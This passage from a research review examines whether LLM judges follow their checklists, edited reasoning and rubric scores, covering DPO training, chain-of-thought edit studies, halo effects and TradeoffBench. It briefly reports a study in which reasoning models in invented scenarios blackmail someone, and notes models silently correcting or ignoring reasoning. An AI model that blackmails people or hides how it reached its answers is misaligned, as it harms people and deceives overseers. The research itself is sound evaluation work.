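| Qwen 3 235B | 70 | 86 | 10 | 1 |
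| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 17 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 66 | 59 | 75 |
| Average of all twelve models | 46 | 48 | 46 | 51 |

The averages barely change between prompts, but Qwen 3 32B's fact-checking results changed much more. Its verdicts matched its own checklist about 85% of the time under both the standard and the strongest prompt. Their match with the edited checklist rose from 60% to 84%, so the strongest prompt removed almost all of the drop caused by the edits. The model could clearly follow the edited answers, but under the standard prompt it often didn't. It may have detected the conflict and followed the evidence, or it may have based its verdict on the evidence without consulting the checklist.

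The same instruction had almost no effect on code traces, where Qwen 3 235B's strong faithfulness stayed at about 15% under all three prompts. If the model had only been unsure whether to believe the trace, the instruction should have helped. It seems to compute the answer from the function regardless of the trace, as the direct-solving explanation predicts.

In chemistry, the strongest prompt raised the average match with the edited checklist from 58% to 66%, compared with 61% for the model's own checklist. With this prompt, the models followed edited checklists at least as well as their own, and most of their remaining failures were probably errors in counting or formatting.

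Qwen 3 235B's 1% on fact-checking is so low that the model probably wasn't ignoring the edits. Its accuracy also fell to zero, even though there were only two possible verdicts, so the experimenters' program probably couldn't parse most of its replies.

Telling a judge model to trust its checklist also makes it rely on the mistakes it made when filling the checklist in. Under the strongest prompt, Qwen 3 32B's accuracy on fact-checking fell from 72% to 58%, and the average for all twelve models fell from 59% to 51%. This prompt is better suited to a checklist that an expert has reviewed than to one that the model has filled in alone.

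### Training the model to comply

Somov and colleagues also trained two models, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to follow edits. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses so that it becomes more likely to produce the preferred one. The preferred response gave the verdict that the edited scaffold implied, and the rejected one kept the verdict that the original input implied. The table gives percentages before and after training, and the figures after training are averages over three runs.

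| Model and task | Accuracy | Matches own scaffold | Matches both own and edited scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, chemistry | 30 → 30 | 63 → 86 | 52 → 73 |
| Qwen 3 8B, fact-checking | 63 → 92 | 72 → 93 | 31 → 29 |
| Qwen 3 8B, table claims | 46 → 79 | 28 → 33 | 19 → 26 |
| Qwen 3 8B, code traces | 46 → 59 | 55 → 60 | 30 → 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | 17 → 34 | 35 → 31 | 27 → 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fact-checking | 72 → 71 | 51 → 50 | 26 → 29 |
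| Llama 3.1 8B, table claims | 46 → 76 | 20 → 22 | 17 → 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code traces | 24 → 49 | 32 → 41 | 22 → 34 |

Training raised Qwen 3 8B's strong faithfulness in chemistry from 52% to 73%, the largest gain, and most of the improvement came from applying the scoring rule more reliably to any checklist. In cases where the model had followed its own checklist, the rate at which it also followed the edited one rose only from about 83% to about 85%. Its grades were no more accurate than before.

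On fact-checking, by contrast, training made Qwen 3 8B far more accurate and more self-consistent, but its strong faithfulness stayed near 30%. When an edit corrects a wrong checklist, the preferred response is also the true verdict, so the model may have learned to judge claims better without learning to use the ticks. The training would seem to have worked if we measured only accuracy and the agreement between ticks and verdicts.

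In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained models to depend more on free-form reasoning. They replaced one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measured how much less likely its original answer became. They then trained the model on the continuations in which the replacement had clearly disrupted the reasoning, adding the correct final answer to the strongest examples.

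Their measure of dependence rose by between 48% and 1,722% across Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B on three benchmarks. The largest increase, for Qwen 3 4B on StrategyQA (yes/no questions that take several steps to answer), started from almost nothing. Replacing a step made the model's original answer about 1.03 times less likely before training and about 1.8 times less likely afterwards. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, although Mistral 7B's score on the school maths problems of GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%. A model that scores higher on this measure is also more easily misled by an irrelevant sentence, which is undesirable in a judge.

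Other kinds of training can make written reasoning matter less. Han and colleagues' RFEval benchmark placed flawed arguments in the models' own reasoning. Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the pass rate on this benchmark from 60% to 46% for MiMo 7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo 3 7B. Han and colleagues point out that worked examples train a model to produce the whole text coherently, while this kind of reinforcement learning mostly rewards the format and the correct final answer. A model can earn that reward by correcting a flawed step without saying so.

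### Edits to free-form reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether written steps matter less when a problem is easy. They took problems that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They recorded how often the final answer was wrong.

| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (exam questions) | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) |
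|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4% | 22% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 63% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5% | 3% | 17% |

Gemma's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 87%, 75% and 58%, so the altered step had more effect where the model was weaker. The type of edit doesn't explain this, because when Jia and Mu changed numbers, Gemma's answer was wrong 65% of the time in hard multi-step arithmetic and 4% of the time on GSM8K. Human annotators put the rate on BIG-Bench Hard at 24% in a random sample, below the 44% from the automatic labels but still above the rates for the other two sets.

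The DeepSeek model, trained to reason at length, resisted the altered steps even though it was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets, so the ability to solve the problem directly can't fully explain its resistance. Jia and Mu suggest that reinforcement learning gave it a stronger habit of checking its work. They are less sure how often models openly corrected a step and how often they silently ignored it, because those figures changed greatly with the wording of the labelling instructions.

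Results on medical questions are similar. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) covers 14 models and four benchmarks, and the median change in accuracy after corrupting the reasoning was about zero.

Whether a model ignores an edit may also depend on where the edit came from. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 235B, in invented scenarios where a model might blackmail someone. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as an expression of doubt. Sentences that people had written, or that came from another context, had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

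Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can make reasoning look less influential than it is, partly because the edits trigger error correction. Flipping a tick could likewise understate a checklist's influence if the model was almost certain of the original answer. Experimenters could test this by comparing what happens when they flip ticks the model was confident about and ticks it nearly answered the other way.

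### Is it a fault to ignore a wrong edit?

Some researchers treat resistance to edits as a strength. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on maths, science and logic problems that all of them could solve. They edited the models' reasoning in seven ways, such as adding false facts, wrong steps or unrelated text from Wikipedia, and sampled eight continuations after each edit. A model succeeded if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most models came close to a perfect score, and the larger ones generally did best.

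In one example, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model replied "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Models expressed such doubt much more often after false or irrelevant insertions. When the researchers instead paraphrased the reasoning in a more assertive style, the models expressed doubt less often than usual and made more mistakes.

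A judge with this ability could protect a student from a careless edit. Jia and Mu add that when an edit doesn't change the answer, the model may still have reached that answer by the kind of reasoning it wrote down. If someone does a sum in their head and then writes out the working, altering a digit on the page won't change their answer.

But the teacher who edits the form may be right and the judge wrong. If the judge keeps its grade without flagging the conflict, it overrides the teacher's correction, and the form no longer explains the grade. If an exam board keeps the form as a record, anyone who later checks it will find ticks that don't add up to the grade.

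Han and colleagues' coherence criterion is a reasonable compromise. A model may reject the flawed reasoning if it identifies the flaw, but it may not correct the answer without explanation. A full pass also requires the flawed reasoning to change the model's later reasoning or its answer. A model that points out the flaw and returns straight to its original conclusion therefore fails their test, whereas von Recum and colleagues count the same recovery as a success.

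The coherence requirement would also suit a judge with an explicit scoring rule. Its score should either follow the edited ticks or come with a stated reason for departing from them. Somov and colleagues' test did not allow for such an explanation.

Models may not be able to report that someone has changed their work. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited half of the reasoning texts they gave to GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B. Even when warned that edits were possible, the models were usually only a little better than chance at guessing which texts had changed, and without the warning they were no better than chance.

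When Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of edit to look for and asked where it was, the models rarely found a deleted or paraphrased step, but they found an irrelevant inserted step between 43% and 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. These edits didn't include plainly false statements, which a model can reject without suspecting that someone else wrote them.

A model's response to an edit can depend heavily on who it thinks wrote the text. When Han and colleagues ran their maths test on two closed models through a conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 87% of the time. GPT-5.1, which often attributed the flawed reasoning to the user, passed only 13% of the time. A judge might likewise respond differently to a changed tick if the form labelled it as the teacher's correction rather than the judge's own answer.

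## Does the overall verdict follow from the scores on the separate criteria?

A model judge's overall verdict can be hard to predict from its scores on the separate criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested four judges and found that these scores left 26% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. This may be partly because many rubrics have no rule for resolving conflicts between criteria. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, found that when criteria conflict under such rubrics, judges often pick a winner without stating which criterion they put first.

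### Predicting a verdict from five scores

In the chemistry-grading experiments, the grade was the number of ticks. A judge that compares two answers on criteria such as correctness and style, then picks the better one overall, usually has no set rule for combining its scores. Researchers can't check its verdicts by addition, but they can look for a formula that would have produced them.

Feuer and colleagues did this with Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that users asked models on the website Chatbot Arena. For each question, the judge compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. It rates the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using five labels from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The judge is then instructed to consider how much each criterion matters for the question and to give an overall verdict on the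 same scale.

If the labels become numbers from 1 to 5, a regression can find the weights that predict the verdicts best:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

The share of variance that the scores explain is called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the verdicts from their average)

Suppose a judge's verdicts on four pairs are 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the formula predicts 1.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 4.5. The verdicts average 3, so their squared distances from the average add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. The squared errors of the predictions add up to 1, which is 10% of that total, so the scores explain the other 90% of the variance.

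A judge might also combine its scores in a more complex way, such as counting style only when the answer is correct. Feuer and colleagues therefore tried a second formula, which adds terms for the square of each score and the product of each pair, and used whichever formula fitted better.

| Judge | Explained by the simple formula | Explained by the extended formula | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
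| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 74% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 55% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 46% | 48% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 37–38% | 39–40% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 26% | 29% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 7–10% | 10–13% | 87.4–90.5% |

The extended formula adds only two to four percentage points, so the judges were probably not following a slightly more complicated rule of this kind. Reasoning before the verdict improved the fit for both models that could do it, but still left more than half the variance unexplained. All four judges are now old, and newer ones may do better.

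An unexplained variance of 26% doesn't mean that 26% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts contradict its scores, because many of the errors could be as small as the difference between "better" and "much better".

### Other reasons for a poor fit

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges fail to apply the rubric as instructed. But a judge can follow its instructions and still get a low R².

One possible cause is that the researchers' program recorded "no preference" when it couldn't find a rating in the judge's reply. This happened in 0.06% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and in roughly 8% to 40% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the set-up. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened with 33% of the safety ratings but almost none of the correctness ratings. These false ties weaken the link between scores and verdicts, and they probably account for some of DeepSeek's poor result. They can't account for QwQ-32B's,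 because its unexplained variance without reasoning was about 60% both in a set-up where about 1% of ratings were missing and in one where 5% were.

Random variation also lowers the fit between the scores and the verdict. A judge that finds two answers almost equal may call the pair a tie on one run and prefer A on the next, with the same five scores. The verdict then doesn't follow from the scores, even though the judge isn't using a hidden criterion. Researchers could estimate this effect by running the judge several times from the same filled-in scores and measuring how much the verdict varies.

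Telling the judge to weigh the criteria afresh for each question creates a subtler problem. Suppose half the questions are maths problems, which the judge scores only on correctness, and half are requests for poems, which it scores only on style. Every verdict then follows exactly from one score. But the regression uses the same weights for every question, and the best fit gives each criterion a weight of one half. If correctness and style vary equally and are uncorrelated, the regression explains only 50% of the variance in the verdicts.

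That defence of the judges depends on the criteria varying separately. If correctness and style had a correlation of 0.93 across those same comparisons, the judge would reach much the same verdicts using either one, and the formula would explain more than 96%.

A high R², like a mark that matches the ticks, is evidence of self-consistency but not of causal reliance.

### When the criteria collapse into one

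In one set-up, Feuer and colleagues found that the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93. This is odd because scores on some criteria should differ. A longer answer, for example, is often more complete but less concise, and the prompt told the judges not to mix criteria. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that five nominally separate criteria behave almost like one.

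This finding seems to conflict with the poor fit, because if a judge based both its scores and its verdict on one overall impression, the verdict would be easy to predict from the scores. The two results are compatible if the correlations describe each model's average scores over many questions and the regression describes single comparisons, since random errors largely cancel out in averages. The judges would then be fairly consistent about which models are better on every criterion, but erratic about individual answers.

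Some of the correlation may also come from the wide range of models compared, from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A very weak model writes answers that are less correct, less complete and worse in style, so even a perfect judge would rank the models similarly on all three criteria.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that how consistently checklist items rank answers can depend greatly on the answers being marked. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers so that the correct tick for every item was known. A standard measure of this consistency was 0.522 for the judge's ticks and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the measure from 0.01 to 0.68.

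Zhu therefore recommends also computing any such statistic on correct scores, to see what an error-free judge would get. Nobody has done this for the five criteria in Arena-Hard Auto, so we don't know how much of the 0.93 comes from the judges. Comparisons between judges on the same benchmark are safer, because all the judges score the same answers.

An earlier study by Feuer and others, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), used the same five criteria and found a more mixed pattern. Style scores correlated perfectly with the overall score, conciseness scores correlated only weakly, and most models received nearly identical scores for safety. Feuer and others conclude that judges implicitly give more weight to style and completeness. The correlation would look the same if the judge's overall opinion of an answer influenced its style score instead.

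### The halo effect in people and models

This second pattern is a form of the halo effect, which psychologists have long observed in people. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the term to a 1920 paper by Thorndike.

A halo is sometimes justified. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interviews, distinguishes valid from invalid halo. If good writers tend to be good at both grammar and argument, a general impression of an essay is useful evidence about each, and the halo is valid. An invalid halo comes from something irrelevant. In one experiment that the study describes, people expected more attractive students to do better academically, but attractiveness did not correlate with the students' actual results.

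Human ratings on separate criteria often correlate much less than 0.93. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award* examined reviewers' scores for applications to a US research grant. The highest correlation between any two criteria was 0.63, between the applicant's mentor and the research environment. Correlations with the overall score ranged from 0.49 for the environment to 0.78 for the research plan. But people who apply for a competitive grant are mostly strong candidates, and reviewers used only a narrow part of the scale for several criteria, which lowers correlations. Models ranging from OPT-125M to GPT-4 vary widely in quality, which raises correlations.

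These reviewers weighted the criteria unequally, and so do reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* reports a regression like Feuer and colleagues', but on human reviewers' scores for grant applications. The score for the research approach had more than twice the effect on the overall score of the next most important criterion. Adding other facts about the application and the applicant raised the explained variance by only one percentage point, so those facts predicted little beyond what the criterion scores already did.

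A fair comparison needs people and models to score the same work with the same rubric. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) comes closest to this. Twelve model judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, scored 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on five criteria. The average correlation between criteria was between 0.48 and 0.79, depending on the judge, compared with 0.64 in the human scores. On these essays, the judges did not treat the criteria as interchangeable.

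Sunkavalli then tried to separate the halo from real differences between essays. A statistical model predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, this suggests that the judge favours that essay overall. Sunkavalli measures the halo by the correlation between these surpluses.

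On two sets of American school essays that trained people had also scored by criterion, eleven of the judges showed less halo than one might expect:

| Essay set | Judges: range | Judges: median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On either set, no model judge showed a stronger halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. An earlier comparison in the same study had suggested that models show more halo than people, but it used different essays and rubrics for the two groups, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open. The measure is sensitive to which raters are included in the calculation. When the models were left out, the same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26. Asking for each criterion's score in a separate call roughly halved the median halo in six low-cost judges,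 from 0.31 to 0.16.

### How an Elo-style ranking hides the noise

People mostly consult Arena-Hard Auto for its ranking of models, which looks very stable. The benchmark produces this ranking by turning each five-point verdict into a win or a loss, counting a strong preference three times as heavily as a weak one. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single number for its strength, much like an Elo rating in chess. The difference between two models' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other.

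When Feuer and colleagues ran their regression on these final ratings, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. The simple formula had explained 70% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's raw verdicts. Someone who saw only the ratings would think the judge applied the rubric almost perfectly.

Much of this improvement comes from averaging. If a single verdict has a typical random error of one point, the average of 500 verdicts has a typical error of 1/√500, or about 0.045 points. The ranking therefore has very little noise, even though each comparison is as noisy as before.

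The small number of models makes a good fit even easier. GPT-4o-mini judged about a dozen models, and the extended formula has 21 coefficients. With one data point per model, the formula would fit perfectly whatever the judge had done, so its 100% fit is no evidence that the judge followed the rubric.

Giving each model one number also forces the models into a single order, which can't represent a cycle where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. Arena-Hard Auto can't detect such a cycle, because its judge compares each model only with the baseline.

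Averaging is reasonable for someone who only wants to know which model the judge prefers in general. It won't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for a certain style, because that bias shifts all 500 comparisons in the same direction. A stable ranking also doesn't show that any single verdict is reliable, and single verdicts matter when a student has one essay graded or a model in training is rewarded for one answer.

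### Rubrics that leave the winner open

A verdict can also fail to follow from the scores because the rubric doesn't specify how to combine them. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A tells the user to walk or take the bus, adding that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Response B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria and no weights, so both weightings below are compatible with it.

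| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | yes | no | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | yes | no | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | no | yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | no | yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, B wins by the same score under the second, and they tie with equal weights. A judge could fill in all eight boxes correctly and still have no basis in the rubric for choosing either response.

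In the general test, let x_k be +1 if criterion k favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it favours neither, and let w_k be the criterion's weight. A's lead is the sum of w_k × x_k. A program finds the smallest and largest leads that any permitted weighting can produce, which here are −0.4 and +0.4. The rubric supports a winner only if the whole range lies on one side of zero.

Pan and colleagues use the term *silent value completion* for a verdict in which the judge picks a winner when the rubric supports none, without stating the extra premise needed, such as "cost matters more than brevity". The term describes only the output, not what happened inside the model. Feuer and colleagues invited this behaviour by telling their judges to think about the weights for each question without requiring them to write the weights down. Readers of those verdicts therefore can't tell whether the judge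 considered the trade-offs carefully.

### TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to find out what judges do in such cases. It consists of simple tasks, such as saying whether 66 or 11 is larger, with pairs of artificial responses. Five yes/no criteria cover correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In the 66-or-11 example, both responses give the right number. Response A includes a supporting fact that B leaves out, but exceeds the word limit. Each response is better on one criterion, so the pair is a conflict.

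In the main test, the judge saw none of the text, only a list of results on five criteria (such as "same, A only, same, B only, same") and an explicit rule. It had to name a winner if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, call the pair equal if all five results were "same", and otherwise answer "underdetermined". The judge was not allowed to invent weights or priorities, or to go by the majority of criteria.

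Six open models took this test with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, and without a reasoning mode. All six were right on every one of the 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and the 289 equal pairs. On the 1,345 conflicts, they often named a winner all the same:

| Model | Conflicts in which it named a winner | Same response chosen after swapping A and B |
|---|---|---|
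| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 119 (9%) | 0 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 140 (10%) | 102 |
| OLMo Hybrid 7B | 237 (18%) | 62 |
| Phi-4 14B | 301 (22%) | 165 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 345 (26%) | 72 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 |

The last column comes from a second run in which the researchers swapped the labels of the two responses. A judge with a real preference for one response should choose it under either label. The six models did this 577 times in total, and each time the model chose the response that won on more criteria, following the majority rule that the prompt forbade.

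The 577 choices are only about a quarter of the unsupported winners from the first run. Most of the others depended on the order of the responses. On 766 pairs, GLM-4 9B chose whichever response was labelled A in each run. Mistral Small named a winner only when the response labelled A also had the majority. The models seem to have had a mild tendency to count criteria, along with a preference for the first position. Many of the 577 choices also involve the same pairs, so they provide much less evidence than 577 independent choices would.

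Reasoning almost eliminated unsupported verdicts when models were given only the criterion scores. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen 3 8B, EXAONE 4.0 32B and the newer Qwen 3.8 27B on every combination of five results, written in three formats. With reasoning on, the models named a winner that the scores didn't support in 2 of 9,720 judgements. With reasoning off and the other settings unchanged, they did so in 2,075, or 21%.

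When the models did not reason, the format of the results mattered a great deal. Qwen 3 8B broke the rule 79% of the time when the results appeared as words, 28% when they appeared as +1, 0 and −1, and 8% when they appeared in a table. There were two failures with reasoning. In one, Qwen 3 8B missed an entry that favoured B. In the other, EXAONE chose the majority's winner after its reasoning mentioned a four-to-one conflict.

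### A strong judge with no stated trade-off

Even a judge that follows a rule reliably needs the prompt to state it. Pan and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for 400 cases in total. When the prompt stated the rule, the model correctly declined to name a winner in all 400. Qwen 3.8 27B named a winner in 31 cases and Qwen 3 8B in 84.

In another version, GPT-6.1-sol had to compare the responses on the five criteria and give an overall assessment, without a rule for weighing the criteria against each other. It could explain its answer, and it could still answer "underdetermined". It named a winner in 176 cases (44%), even though its own results on the criteria conflicted in every one of them. In 119 cases (29.8% of the conflicts), the reply gave no reason for putting an advantage on one criterion above an advantage on another. Fifty-two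 of those replies contained only the criterion results and the verdict.

One could reply that listing criteria without weights implies that they count equally. GPT-6.1-sol's behaviour is consistent with that reading. It named a winner in 23 of 24 cases where one response led on four criteria and the other on one, but in only 8 of 148 where each led on one. Whenever it named a winner and one response led on more criteria, it chose that response. Counting the criteria equally is a sensible default, and calling the verdicts unsupported holds the judge to a strict standard. The prompt also allowed an explanation but did not ask for one.

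But the default is hard to rely on when nobody has stated it. When the criteria split two to one, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner 66% of the time and mostly declined to pick one in the remaining cases. Someone who saw only the rubric and the criterion results couldn't have known which it would do.

The model stated its trade-offs more often when it judged ordinary responses. Pan and colleagues took 73 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 36 of the 37 cases where it reported a conflict, and stated its trade-off in 29 of them. Perhaps it is easier to explain why truthfulness should outweigh helpfulness than why a required word should outweigh a word limit. The sample is too small to show with much confidence how often the model leaves out its trade-off in practice.

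People disagree about these trade-offs too. In 23 of the 73 pairs, all four human raters agreed on which response each criterion favoured, and the criteria conflicted. In 7 of those 23, some raters still preferred opposite responses overall. They never split this way when they agreed that one response was at least as good on every criterion. More accurate criterion scores wouldn't settle those seven disagreements.

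### Declaring the trade-off

Pan and colleagues propose that people or a judge model score each criterion, and that a program then check whether every permitted weighting gives the same winner. If so, the program names that winner. If not, it either leaves the pair undecided or applies an additional written premise, so readers can see which verdicts come from the original rubric and which depend on the added premise. The final step is to compare both groups of verdicts with the judgements of the people whose preferences the system is meant to reflect.

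A rubric with points, like HealthBench's, shows how much each criterion counts, so a doctor who thinks a criterion deserves 10 points instead of 7 can say so. A premise about weights can also be much looser than a full set of points. Pan and colleagues tried a looser premise on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared models on four criteria (task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety) and chose an overall winner. They assumed that each criterion should have a weight between 0.20 and 0.40, with the four weights adding up to 1.

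Suppose A is better on three criteria and B on one. The weighting most favourable to B puts 0.40 on its criterion and 0.60 on A's three, so A wins under every permitted weighting. If A is better on two criteria, B is better on one and they are equal on the fourth, B's criterion can again have 0.40, with 0.20 on each of A's two. A's criteria then also total 0.40, so A and B tie and the program doesn't name a winner.

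The program could decide 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons without the premise and 80.5% with it. The additional verdicts were less reliable: where the human rater had a clear overall preference, 3.9% of them went against it, compared with 0.9% of the verdicts that needed no premise. A different premise let trust and safety have a weight of up to 0.55. The program then left a comparison undecided when safety alone opposed the majority, which avoided 14 errors and lowered the share of comparisons decided to 79.7%.

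Combining the scores into a verdict still requires deciding how much each criterion counts. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing rubric-based judges typically give every criterion the same weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a model compare the importance of criteria two at a time and turns the answers into weights, which improved accuracy at predicting preferences by up to 5.79% over equal weights. But *From Structure to Validity* found no consistent gain from alternative weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* also acknowledges that a model may lack the knowledge to weigh criteria in a specialised field such as medicine.

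Another approach is to infer the weights from people's choices. Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier comparisons from each of 80 MultiPref raters to narrow down that rater's weights. This let the program decide 110 more cases. The rater had a clear preference in 106 of these, and the program got 16 of those 106 wrong.

A declared rule for combining scores does not improve the scores themselves. On the 23 MultiPref pairs where all four people saw a conflict between criteria, Pan and colleagues told four reasoning judges to name a winner only if it was no worse on any criterion. GPT-6.1-sol still named one in 16 of 45 valid replies, Qwen 3 8B in 25 of 46, Qwen 3.8 27B in 35 of 46 and Qwen 3.5 9B in 25 of 29. All of these verdicts followed from the judge's own criterion scores, which showed no conflict.

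Human raters' scores are not interchangeable either. When Pan and colleagues applied the same rule to a MultiPref rater's own criterion scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 cases. When they used the average scores of the other three raters instead, the result contradicted the rater's preference in 780 cases.

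## Do model judges apply each criterion as it is written?

The best recent models usually apply a single criterion correctly, but small, older ones often don't. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest judges matched human labels about as well as individual human annotators did. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed criteria and found that the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B reversed its verdict in at most 32% of cases. Stronger judges also make mistakes, especially when a criterion contains a negation or when they check several criteria in one call.

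Most of these experiments ask the judge for a yes or no on one criterion, so here that yes or no is the verdict.

### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

Bagaria and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B mark responses by four small models against HealthBench's medical criteria. They then trained a text classifier, a program much smaller than Qwen, to predict each verdict from the wording of the criterion, without the conversation or the response.

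The classifier's balanced accuracy on held-out examples was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the responses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on yes verdicts and the accuracy on no verdicts. Always giving the more common verdict would yield a balanced accuracy of only 50%, but an ordinary accuracy of between 78% and 89% on the main HealthBench set. The classifier also beat chance on ResearchRubrics, a set of criteria for research reports.

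Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be predictable from the criteria, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Many responses to a medical question will advise seeing a doctor, and few will give a specific dose of clotting factor. A classifier can learn these differences from the criteria alone, so predictable verdicts don't necessarily mean that the judge decides from the criterion and barely reads the response.

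HealthBench's penalty items make the verdicts even easier to predict. A yes on one of these items means that the response has a fault, so if most responses avoid that fault, a perfect judge will mostly answer no. Bagaria and colleagues found that "fail" and "not" appeared more often in criteria that received a no. We would expect this from an accurate judge as well as from one that reacts to negative words.

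A better test would train the same classifier on doctors' verdicts. If those were equally predictable, the result would reveal nothing about the judge.

### Reversing the response or the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues also ran two experiments that avoid this problem by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. In the first, Mistral 7B wrote two responses for each of 500 HealthBench conversations, one meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each response separately. The criterion is equally difficult both times, so its difficulty can't be the reason if the judge gives both responses the same verdict.

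There were 493 valid pairs. The last column shows what a judge would get by tossing a coin.

| Verdict on the response meant to meet the criterion | Verdict on the response meant to violate it | Share of pairs | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 37.7% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 17.8% | 25% |
| Yes | Yes | 21.7% | 25% |
| No | No | 22.7% | 25% |

Only the first row is correct. The judge got about 60% of the individual verdicts right, not much better than guessing.

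The second row is odd because a judge that ignored the response would give the same verdict twice. Random variation probably explains some of these backward changes, since Bagaria and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's replies vary from run to run. Others may come from the test material, since Mistral 7B is itself a small model and may not always have written a medical response that met a demanding criterion. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand, but acknowledge that badly constructed responses and ambiguous criteria may have contributed to the failures.

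The second experiment, which used 1,000 conversations, kept the response fixed and had Mistral 7B reverse the criterion. Qwen2.5-7B reversed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for responses written by Gemma 7B and in 32.2% for those written by Llama 3.1 8B.

The judge answered no to both versions of the criterion in 82.4% of all cases for Gemma's responses and 64.7% for Llama's, which accounts for almost all the failures. Some of these pairs of answers may be correct. Suppose a criterion requires the response to state that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and the reversed version requires it to state that they do. A response that never mentions antibiotics fails both. But if the reversed version only requires the response not to make the original statement, the same response meets it, and the second no is a mistake. The totals combine both kinds of reversal, so the true failure rates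 could be well below 83% and 68%.

These experiments still give good reason to distrust Qwen2.5-7B's judgements on medical criteria, but they don't show that model judges in general ignore the content of a criterion.

### How stronger judges do

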